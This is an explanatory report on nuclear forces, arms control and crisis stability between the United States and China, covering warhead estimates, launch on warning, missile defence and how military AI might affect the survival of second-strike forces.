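# Nuclear arms control and crisis stability between the United States and China in the age of military AI

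## The two nuclear forces and the meaning of crisis stability

The United States and China are two of the nine countries with nuclear weapons. The United States is replacing every type of missile, submarine and bomber in its nuclear force, and China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2019 (Zhang, *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, 2026). No treaty limits how many nuclear weapons either country can have. Both militaries are also adopting artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, sort intelligence and plan operations, and some of that software is closely connected to the nuclear forces. Officials and researchers disagree about whether AI makes nuclear war between the two countries more likely, and which agreements could reduce the risk.

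The crisis that planners worry about most concerns Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. In one scenario, a Chinese blockade has led to fighting, and American aircraft have bombed radars and missile bases on the Chinese mainland. China sends its DF-26 missile launchers out of their garrisons and into the hills. The DF-26 can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead about 4,000 kilometres, far enough to reach the American bases on Guam. American satellites show the launchers moving but not which warheads they carry. In Beijing, officers have lost contact with several radars and know that American submarines are trying to follow China's missile submarines. They cannot tell whether the Americans are attacking only the conventional missiles or the nuclear ones too. Neither leader wants a nuclear war, but each has an adviser who says that the country's nuclear weapons may not survive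 another day of fighting.

Parts of the story have a basis in current forces. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, publishes regular estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, its analysts Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) warn that the United States could mistake preparations to fire a conventionally armed DF-26 missile for a nuclear launch, and respond with nuclear weapons or even use them first. Specialists call this mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or networks "entanglement". "Inadvertent escalation" occurs when one side provokes an escalation it did not foresee because it did not expect the other side to see its act as escalatory.

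### Stability and the pressure to strike first

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by using nuclear weapons first or fears losing its own forces if it waits. Suppose a leader expects a loss of *A* if the enemy strikes first, a loss of *F* if the leader's own side strikes first and the enemy retaliates with whatever it has left, and no loss if neither side strikes. If the leader puts the probability of an enemy strike at *p*, the expected loss is *pA* from waiting and *F* from striking, so waiting is better as long as *p* is smaller than *F*/*A*.

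Suppose *A* is 100. If the enemy could still inflict a loss of 90 after absorbing a first strike, the leader should wait unless an enemy attack is more than 90 per cent likely. If the enemy could inflict only 20, striking becomes the better choice once the leader thinks an attack is more than 20 per cent likely. The enemy's leader faces the same calculation, and each leader's suspicion increases the other's. No government decides by such a formula, and it leaves out a good deal, including failed attacks, orders that go astray, and leaders' reasons for restraint other than the size of their losses. But it distinguishes two changes that can wreck stability, one in how many weapons would survive an attack and the other in what each side believes the other is about to do.

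A country's second-strike force consists of the weapons that would survive an attack and could still retaliate. Counterforce attacks target the other side's nuclear weapons and their command system, so a strong counterforce capability on one side threatens the other's second-strike force. The total number of warheads matters less here than how they are distributed among missiles. If two countries each have 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, and planners want two warheads for every silo they attack, the attacker uses all 100 missiles to destroy 50 and ends up worse off than its victim. If every missile instead carries six warheads, 34 missiles can cover all 100 enemy silos, and the enemy stands to lose 600 warheads.

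In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kristensen and Korda (2026) describe how missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) put pressure on leaders to fire in a crisis before they lose their best weapons. The American and Chinese silo forces are fairly reassuring on this point, because each American silo missile now carries a single warhead and China does not appear to have put multiple warheads on the missiles in its new silo fields. Either country could change that. The United States has enough warheads in storage to double the number on its silo missiles.

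Arms-race stability is the condition in which, over years rather than hours, neither side feels pressed to enlarge its forces because of what the other is building. A country can damage it while improving crisis stability, for instance by building many new missiles so that some will survive an attack. Arms control is any agreed or reciprocal restraint on weapons or their use, including treaties, political pledges and matched unilateral steps. Many of its smaller forms are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and launch notices, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons.

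### The two forces in numbers

The United States has about six times as many usable warheads as China. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for both countries in January 2026. The US estimate is more reliable because Washington has disclosed the exact size of its stockpile up to September 2023, when it had 3,748 warheads, while Beijing has never disclosed the size of its own.

| | United States | China |
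|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | about 3,700 | about 620 |
| Of these, deployed with operational forces | about 1,770 | perhaps 34, very uncertain |
| Land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles | 400 with missiles, plus 50 empty silos in reserve | 475, not all with missiles |
| Land-based launchers for shorter-range nuclear-capable missiles | none | 300, about a third with a nuclear role |
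| Ballistic missile submarines | 14, for up to 280 missiles | 6, for up to 72 missiles |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 20 |

The second row shows a larger gap than the first. A warhead counts as deployed if it is on a missile or at a base with operational forces. In *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count 400 deployed American warheads on land-based missiles, roughly 970 on submarines, 300 at bomber bases and about 100 at air bases in Europe. The submarines alone carry more warheads than China owns. China stores nearly all of its warheads separately from its missiles and would have to load them in a crisis.

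On land, however, China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States, mainly because since 2020 it has been building 320 silos in three desert fields at Yumen, Hami and Yulin. The number of silos that hold missiles is disputed. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100, about a third of the total. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading. They do not think this refutes the Pentagon's estimate, because a satellite that passes once a day can miss loading done overnight.

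The warhead count is subject to the same doubt. The Pentagon says China has a little over 600 warheads. The Federation's analysts can reach that number from the forces they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Their own estimate of 620 therefore includes many warheads for missiles that China is still fielding, and it is not a fully independent check on the Pentagon's figure.

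The Pentagon also expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. According to Kristensen and colleagues, this projection appears to assume that growth will continue at the 2019 to 2023 rate. To reach 1,000 from 620, China would have to add about 75 to 95 warheads a year, depending on whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2030. Kristensen and Korda's estimate rose by only 20 during 2025, and the Pentagon itself reports slower production. American projections have been too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the total in the low 200s.

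China could still reach the projected number of warheads, but not at last year's pace. Its stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium are large enough for roughly 1,000 warheads, and it now has far more launchers than it has armed. Even at 1,000 warheads, China would have just over a quarter of the present American stockpile. The Pentagon has stopped repeating an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035.

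Not every weapon in the table can reach the other country. All 475 of China's intercontinental launchers can launch missiles that can reach the continental United States. China's newest submarine missile, the JL-3, has a range of about 10,000 kilometres, so it can reach the American north-west from China's northern waters but no part of the continental United States from the South China Sea. China's bombers and the DF-26 are regional weapons. About 200 American bombs are tactical, meaning fighter aircraft would carry them for use in a regional war, and roughly half of those are in Europe.

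### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the American nuclear force, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under the treaty's own counting rules. (Strategic weapons are, roughly, those with the range to reach the other side's homeland.) The treaty also provided for verification, the means by which one side checks that the other is complying. Before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications about their forces.

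In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Knox (2026) points out that the US and Russian arsenals are free of treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Knox estimates that each country could add hundreds of warheads to its missiles and bombers within weeks, and that their deployed forces could double within a few years. Although the treaty bound only the United States and Russia, this possible buildup matters to China because any warheads the United States adds to counter Russia could also reach China. The United States holds about 1,930 warheads in reserve, three times China's whole stockpile.

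No treaty has ever limited the size of China's nuclear forces. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which China belongs, recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state and sets no ceiling on its arsenal. China has signed but not ratified the treaty that bans nuclear tests. A future agreement with China would therefore have no earlier count or inspection practice to build on. To explain why the arsenal is growing, Zhang argues that its size has always followed the leadership's view of who the main adversary is.

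### What each government says about using nuclear weapons

China's national defence policy promises "no first use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances", and adds that China will never use or threaten to use them against states that have none. A government white paper repeated the pledge in November 2025. According to Liang's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026), the white paper also said that China keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security". Beijing has never said how large that minimum is, and the white paper does not acknowledge the new silos.

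It is harder to judge how far an adversary can rely on the pledge. Storing warheads away from missiles is consistent with it, because a country that planned to strike first would want them ready. But Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons, and the Pentagon believes that Beijing would consider first use if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that the government has abandoned the pledge and think that its threshold for nuclear use is probably high. In the Taiwan crisis above, bombs were already falling on missile bases, so the exception those officials described might have applied.

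The United States has never adopted a no-first-use policy. In its most recent published review of nuclear policy, from 2022, it reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests and those of its allies and partners. It also rejected a "sole purpose" policy, under which the weapons would serve only to deter or answer nuclear attack, though it kept that as a long-term goal. American war plans include both limited and large strikes, and American targeting has long concentrated on the enemy's nuclear and other military forces, an approach known as counterforce. Because counterforce is part of normal American planning, a Chinese officer could fear such a strike without assuming any change in American policy.

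U.S. nuclear strategy may be changing, however. In August 2026, *Pentagon plots new nuclear options for Trump* (Phillips, 2026) relayed an NBC report of a classified Pentagon strategy that stresses tactical nuclear weapons to give the president more options in a regional conflict with China or Russia. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, led the work. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) criticized this shift. In November, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley called on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop the plans, according to *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026). Supporters of tactical weapons generally argue that a president with only very large nuclear options cannot make a believable threat. Critics answer that small nuclear weapons make it easier to order a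 first nuclear strike, and that nobody knows how to stop a nuclear exchange once it begins.

### Command systems and launch on warning

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. It has five main parts, which come into play roughly in order during an attack:

- Satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and radars on the ground then track the missiles in flight.
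- Warning centres compare these reports, try to weed out false ones, and estimate what the enemy has fired and where it will land.
- A leader hears the assessment and decides. In the United States the president alone can order nuclear use. In China the order comes from the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.
- Communication links carry the order to submarines, aircraft, silos and mobile launchers, and have to keep working while the country is under attack.
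- Crews confirm that the order is genuine and follow fixed procedures to carry it out.

Much of this equipment is old and ordinary. The American silo fields still use copper cable, and the Air Force has found it must replace more than 7,500 miles of it with optical fibre for its next missile, the Sentinel. The two countries' procedures differ because their forces do. Analysts describe a Chinese sequence of six stages, from day-to-day readiness through three rising levels of alert to a preparatory order and then a launch order. American satellites would detect signs of some of the middle stages, such as launchers leaving their bases, and American officers would have to judge whether China was protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them.

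Launch on warning means firing missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so detection, assessment, decision and launch must all fit within that time. The United States and Russia have kept missiles ready for this for decades, and the Pentagon believes China is building the same ability, which China calls "early warning counterstrike". To guard against false alarms, the United States and Russia each seek confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor, normally satellites and radar, before a leader authorises retaliation.

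The calculation above supports launch on warning, because a first strike gains much less if the silos will be empty when the attacker's warheads arrive, and so *F* goes up. The argument against it is that no one can recall a ballistic missile, so a country that launches on a false warning starts the war it thought it was answering. A no-first-use state faces this danger as much as any other, since China could launch on a false warning in the sincere belief that it was striking second.

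### What counts as military AI

Military AI here includes several technologies. Image and signal classifiers pick out objects in data, such as a missile launcher in a satellite picture or a submarine in a sonar recording. Decision-support systems sort information, assess threats or recommend actions to a commander. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can summarise intelligence reports or draft military options, and may be part of a decision-support system. Autonomous vehicles are aircraft, boats and submarines that can search for or follow a target with little human direction. Cyber tools find weaknesses in computer networks and help people exploit or repair them.

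None of these uses lets a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, which is the leader's role in the third part of NC3. A rule against that is fairly easy to state. The other uses are harder to write rules for, because a person can keep the whole decision and still depend on software for nearly everything they know about the attack. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias, and a half-hour deadline leaves little time to check.

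Outsiders know little about how much AI either country has put into NC3. Kristensen and Korda write that AI clearly contributes to many such systems by now. They report a general assumption that it mostly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces, and that governments have kept it away from launch authority, targeting and crisis advice. Secrecy makes this assumption hard to test, and the assumption covers only the command system. An intelligence agency or conventional headquarters could run a program entirely outside NC3 that finds mobile launchers in satellite pictures, and the program could still change how many missiles China could expect to have left after a first strike.

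## How AI could make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy

Better sensors threaten crisis stability by lowering *F*, the loss a leader expects after striking first. Striking first minimises expected loss when the perceived chance of an enemy attack exceeds *F*/*A*, where *A* is the loss from being struck first. If *A* is 100, cutting *F* from 90 to 40 lowers that threshold from 90 to 40 per cent. A leader who sees a 50 per cent chance of attack would have waited before the change, but would now strike because the expected loss is 40 from striking and 50 from waiting.

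*F* depends on how many enemy weapons survive the first strike, how many of those get past missile defences, and how much damage each one does. AI could help an attacker reduce the first two. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former senior arms control official at the State Department, describes the reasoning that military planners call damage limitation. On this reasoning, once all-out nuclear war has begun, a country should destroy as many enemy weapons as possible, fast, because it is better to be hit by some of them than by all of them. Ford is writing about a war already under way, but a leader convinced that such a war will start within the hour could reason the same way before it begins.

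The effect is lopsided between the United States and China. A Chinese first strike would miss the American submarines at sea, so China's *F* would stay close to its *A*. Better sensors would mainly lower the American *F*. Chinese leaders who believe this is happening have reason to think an American attack is more likely.

### Finding mobile missiles

China carries many of its land-based missiles on large trucks, which survive only if the attacker does not know where they are when the warheads land. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. It also has many pictures of the launchers, because China parades them through Beijing, and engineers can use those pictures to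 train software to recognise a launcher.

Each type of sensor covers some of the others' gaps. Ordinary satellite cameras take sharp pictures but cannot see through cloud or darkness. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radio echoes collected along the satellite's path, works in both. Other receivers pick up radio traffic from a launcher's crew and escort. Data fusion combines all this into one estimate of the launcher's location, and AI can do it much faster than a team of analysts.

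Speed matters because the launcher keeps moving. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher last seen 30 minutes ago could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. After five minutes the circle is only 35 square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the delay. Launchers mostly keep to roads, so the real search area is smaller in both cases. Winter-Levy says most unclassified models assume that the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. If, for illustration, one warhead could wreck a launcher anywhere in 30 square kilometres, the attacker would need at least 42 warheads for the large circle and two for the small one.

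However, software cannot shorten the missile's flight time, which is part of the delay. An intercontinental missile takes half an hour to arrive, so even an attacker who knew the truck's exact position at launch would need to predict its route or correct the warhead's aim in flight. Firing from closer would reduce the delay. A submarine's missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes (Pimpale, 2026, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*). The circle of possible locations would then be about 140 square kilometres, and covering it would take five warheads on the same assumption.

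False alarms are another limit. Suppose the software finds 90 out of 100 launchers but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the 200,000 ordinary lorries it checks. The attacker then has 290 targets, 200 of which are lorries. A second sensor that makes different mistakes would remove most of the false targets, which is much of the appeal of data fusion. Launcher crews also have cheap ways to avoid detection. Lalwani mentions putting netting over roads and hiding under bridges or in tunnels. In a crisis China could also attack the satellites, although that would be provocative.

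### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly search for submarines by listening. Low-frequency sound travels a long way underwater, but the ocean distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter, while commercial shipping is making the background noisier. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other.

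A navy that loses track of a submarine has to search a much larger area than it would for a truck. A submarine moving at only 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in about 181,000 square kilometres of sea a day after contact is lost. An attacker therefore has to track every submarine continuously until the strike.

AI could help find submarines by picking faint engine sounds out of sonar recordings and combining them with other clues, such as the small disturbance that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. Pimpale also suggests using radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and satellites with lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light. Lidar might find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Pimpale accepts that satellites would give only occasional sightings and that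 underwater drones would have to follow the submarines. Chinese analysts have written about using swarms of such drones against American submarines passing through narrow straits, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point.

Current drones are poorly suited to tracking missile submarines. Most have low endurance and cannot communicate far without being detected. Any fixed network of sensors would have to extend into waters where the other side can sabotage it, and China's missile submarines generally stay near home, where its navy can protect them. A defender can also play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable retaliatory force for at least another 20 years.

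The Cold War record, however, suggests that a country's submarines can remain much easier to track for years before its navy adapts. Winter-Levy also cites work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who found that the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s than people commonly acknowledge. Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, and the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. Even so, the Americans never got close to being able to destroy the whole fleet at once.

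Some authors worry that American submarines could lose their cover too. In a thought experiment in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, before the last of the Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. The paper offers no evidence that such a speed-up is coming. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, whose author takes the threat to submarines seriously enough to recommend that the United States build truck-mounted missiles of its own.

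### How many launchers would survive

Let *q* be the chance that the attacker finds a given launcher and *k* the chance of destroying it once found. Out of 100 launchers, the expected number of survivors is 100 × (1 − *qk*). Take *k* as 0.9:

| Chance of being found (*q*) | Expected survivors out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 1.0 | 10 |

Early improvements in sensors greatly reduce the number of launchers that survive, but ten survive even when sensors are perfect, because some weapons miss or fail. Silos are already in the bottom row because everyone knows where they are. A silo survives only if the weapons aimed at it miss or fail, and this has become less likely (*k* has risen) as missiles have become more accurate. Pimpale adds that accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a first strike might then kill tens of thousands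 of people instead of millions, which could make a leader less reluctant to order one.

An attacker is much less likely to destroy every target than the averages suggest. If each launcher's fate is independent and each has an 81 per cent chance of being destroyed (0.9 × 0.9), the chance of destroying all 100 is less than one in a billion. With only six targets, the size of China's missile submarine fleet, the same odds give a 28 per cent chance of destroying them all.

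But the launchers' fates are not independent if the attacker uses the same satellites and software to find them all. Suppose the software finds every launcher on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth day some change in camouflage or weather causes it to find none. The average *q* is still 0.9 and the average number of survivors is still 19, but 10 launchers survive on a good day and all 100 survive on a bad one. The attacker may not know which kind of day it is. The defender, meanwhile, worries that one breakthrough in the attacker's software could expose the whole force overnight.

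### Golden Dome and a weakened retaliation

Missile defence is meant to intercept the weapons that survive a first strike. President Trump ordered the system now called Golden Dome in January 2025, and asked for protection against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which includes China. In September 2026, the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, gave a narrower first goal of stopping "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". Decapitation means a surprise strike on the country's leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage, due in 2028, mostly connects existing equipment. A second stage, due in 2035, would add new technologies such as directed energy weapons.

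The most disputed part of Golden Dome is a fleet of orbiting interceptors meant to hit missiles soon after launch. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests of parts of the technology by August 2026, and flight tests begin in 2027. The programme has committed all of the nearly $25 billion that Congress gave it last year, but its next round of funding is uncertain. The Pentagon requested $17.1 billion of it through a special budget bill. Senate appropriators objected to that method in November and offered $9.4 billion through the normal budget instead, as reported in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

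Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) puts it at about $1.2 trillion over twenty. The estimates differ partly because they cover different systems. The Pentagon refused to brief CBO on its plans, so CBO priced a system it designed to meet Trump's order. Interceptors in orbit make up about 70 per cent of that system's acquisition cost. They are expensive because satellites in low orbit keep moving, and only a few are close enough to a launch site at any moment. They also sink in the thin upper atmosphere and need replacing after about five years. CBO assumed that stopping ten intercontinental missiles at once could take roughly 7,800 armed satellites (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

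Without the orbital layer, the estimate falls to $448 billion. Guetlein told lawmakers that the Pentagon will not produce interceptors for the boost phase, the first minutes of a missile's flight, if it cannot do so affordably (Defense One, 2026). Nobody outside the programme can confidently predict what the United States will have in 2035.

Hardly any independent experts think Golden Dome will stop a full Chinese or Russian attack. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) see "no prospect" of that for the foreseeable future, because the system would face hundreds or thousands of missiles and warheads travelling among decoys. Even the Congressional Budget Office's trillion-dollar design was meant to counter only a small attack from Russia or China, with no guarantee of success, according to WOGX's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion,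 CBO projects*.

A retaliation after a first strike might be a small attack, though. Suppose a defence can stop at most ten missiles. If China fires 100, 90 get through. If an American first strike has already reduced the 100 to 19, only nine get through, so the same ten interceptions stop more than half of the retaliation instead of a tenth. The surviving crews might also have lost contact with each other, making it harder to fire together and overwhelm the defence. Specialists call this a "ragged retaliation", and Lamb and Grego include it among the smaller attacks that some American experts want to defend against. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes the same idea as "mopping up" what a first strike has missed.

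The example makes defence look easier than it would be. A dozen missiles could carry 60 warheads, by one estimate that Lamb and Grego cite, and each could travel with decoys. Lamb and Grego expect the current ground-based system to remain unreliable for the next 15 years against more than a few missiles, even if those missiles use only simple countermeasures. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, think China could easily develop highly effective ones. AI might help tell warheads from decoys, but it would need good data on Chinese decoys, which China can hide or corrupt by staging misleading missile tests. Chinese planners still have to allow for the chance that these critics are wrong.

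### The case that second-strike forces will survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, mainly because the defender will adapt. Decoys are one cheap way to do so. If each of the 100 launchers had three convincing decoys, and the attacker found 90% of the launchers and decoys, it would have 360 targets, of which 90 were real. An attacker with 200 warheads to spend would on average aim at 50 real launchers and destroy 45. The remaining 55 would survive, the same number as when the sensors could find only half the launchers. The decoys would therefore cancel the whole improvement in *q*, as long as the software could not tell them from real launchers.

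The defender can also use AI, for example by testing netting and dummies against its own recognition software before putting them in the field. The Modern War Institute essay also raises the possibility of inserting false images into an enemy's satellite feed and using swarms of underwater drones that adjust their signatures to imitate missile submarines. Russian and Ukrainian forces already use large numbers of decoys that resemble real equipment on radar and heat sensors as well as to the eye.

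No one can rehearse a disarming strike, either. The attacker has to find and hit every kind of target within minutes, using systems that have never worked together against a real enemy. Winter-Levy sees cyberattack as the most uncertain part, since malware in China's command network might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to find more launchers. But testing the malware on the real network could look like the start of the strike, and a copy of the network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. That seems very unlikely, and the example of the software that fails one day in ten suggests that the president would be right to doubt it.

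Finally, a few warheads may be enough to deter. Damage is not proportional to the number of missiles, because the first ones would presumably go to the largest cities. If 19 surviving missiles could do 60 per cent of the harm of 100, the threshold for striking first is 60 per cent, not 19. Winter-Levy points out that one missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, although China's submarines carry at most 12 missiles each. A state with no working missiles might still deliver a nuclear weapon by torpedo or smuggle one in.

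Pimpale's answer to most of this is cost. Missile defence has always been at a disadvantage because stopping a $1 million missile might take a $10 million interceptor. If AI did most of the engineering and the interceptor cost $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack, and a country with a large lead in AI could build sensors and interceptors faster than its rival could build missiles. Pimpale thinks costs could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s, but the evidence for such a large drop is thin. It includes the accounts of two space launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research, development and administration make up between about half and two-thirds of spending. Removing those costs entirely would make the product two or three times cheaper. For a tenfold reduction, AI would have to cut deeply into the cost of parts and production as well, which Pimpale expects but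 cannot yet show. Netting over a road would also work just as well against a cheaper satellite.

Present evidence favours the sceptics, who doubt that a clean disarming strike is possible. Their argument is weaker in a crisis. The threat of retaliation with even a few warheads is a good reason not to start a war in peacetime, when the chance of being attacked is tiny. But if bombs are already falling on missile bases and a leader puts that chance at 70 per cent, an *F* of 60 still looks better than waiting, even though it would be a catastrophe. The Modern War Institute essay finds that uncertainty about the nuclear balance could make leaders more hesitant to strike first, or could encourage them to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

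China's fears could persist even if the sceptics are right. In a 2018 study quoted by Su and colleagues, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia increasingly worried that technology for tracking mobile launchers would, once mature, "threaten their retaliatory capabilities". A committee of Britain's House of Lords acknowledged a similar danger in 2023. Pimpale expects governments to react long before anyone has built such systems, by adding weapons or preparing to fire them sooner. For China, more launchers and better decoys would be expensive, and preparing to fire sooner would leave less time to check whether an attack is real.

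## How AI could change missile warning and the decision to launch

Launch on warning requires a country to complete seven steps while the enemy's warheads are in flight. Sensors detect a launch, analysts and software classify it, and a second kind of sensor confirms it. Officers then assess whether it is an attack and brief the leader. The leader decides, and the order travels to the crews. AI could make several of these steps faster or more accurate, but its mistakes could also reach the leader before anyone has time to catch them.

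### From the sensor to the launch order

The best public guide to how the United States handles a satellite's first sign of a launch is a 2011 instruction from Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, explains how operators separate a launch from sunlight, aurora and other background noise, then determine whether the missile threatens the United States or its allies. The instruction acknowledges that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". Some of the procedures may have changed since 2011.

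AI is well suited to classification because the task is to sort signals into types. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reviews some of the research that Chinese military engineers have published on it. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and others have built AI models that recognise ballistic missiles using data from several sensors at once. This research does not prove that any Chinese warning centre uses such software. The evidence for American use is no firmer. Hayes has "no doubt" that AI now supplements the US warning system but names no example.

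The United States waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes plans for AI to combine data from many American and allied radars, so that tracking continues if some fail. Officers assess the evidence in a series of conference calls, which start with the early data and move on to choosing a response if the signs of attack grow stronger.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of adopting AI in "the nuclear systems architecture". Yet six months later, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025), by a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications.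 The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "directly" excludes software that sorts information for the people who brief the president. Scholars in China have suggested that AI could offer commanders a list of possible responses, according to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*.

No public source shows AI making the launch decision in either country. An American president chooses from options that planners have mostly prepared in advance, and confirms the order with codes from a card. The order then goes out in short encrypted messages over several radio and satellite routes. Hays reports that the next generation of American nuclear communications satellites will leave room for AI, which could be used to spot faults, for example.

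Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found signs in American documents that AI already helps to diagnose problems in NC3 equipment. Saalman expects China's nuclear orders to go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, describes an automated network that lets leaders skip levels of command in this way, though such automation need not involve AI.

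### The minutes available

Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for a submarine attack. Part of that time is spent passing on information. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Pentagon believes China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. The table allows four minutes for the alert and, as an illustrative assumption, another five for sending the order and launching the missiles.

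| Minutes | Missile from land | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 10 |
| Detection and alert | 4 | 4 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 |
| Left for everything else | 21 | 1 |

Waiting for radar uses up much of the 21 minutes. If the radar picks up the warheads 12 minutes before impact, only seven minutes remain to assess the attack, brief the leader and decide. Kristensen's estimate for China is even shorter, "a couple of minutes of deliberation", according to *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025). If a nearby submarine launched the attack, a leader would have to launch on a warning from a single sensor or accept losing some silos.

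### Is China adopting launch on warning?

China has built the sensors it would need to detect a missile attack. Cheng lists large radars at five sites and three satellites that analysts believe give missile warning, although China describes them as communications satellites. According to the Heritage Foundation's summary of the Pentagon's December 2025 report, China probably added two more satellites in 2024 and early 2025. The report also contains the disputed estimate that China has loaded more than 100 silos. When reporters asked about it, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson did not address the details, according to The Edge Singapore.

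China has also practised launching missiles quickly. In September 2023 it test-launched two intercontinental missiles, according to *Department of Defense Just Released 2024 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2024). They came from training silos, which an article in War on the Rocks takes as a sign that at least some silo units will launch on warning. In December 2024 China fired several more in quick succession, and the Pentagon linked that exercise to early warning counterstrike (Erickson, 2025).

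Chinese military writing is consistent with this. Cheng quotes a 2013 textbook that allowed a launch after "truly ascertaining" that the enemy had fired nuclear missiles but before the warheads landed. The 2020 edition dropped the passage but still called for high alert and rapid response.

Logan and Saunders (2025) conclude in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* that China has the warning systems, alerted forces and command structure for a basic launch-on-warning posture, but does not appear to have adopted one yet. The number of deployed warheads may be the main constraint. Kristensen and Korda estimated that China had deployed about 24 in 2024 and perhaps 34 by January 2026, far too few to arm 100 silos. The exercises show that crews can fire quickly, but not that they fired in response to a warning. The sensors might also be meant for missile defense,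 since a warning system can help intercept missiles as well as support retaliation (Carnegie Endowment, 2015).

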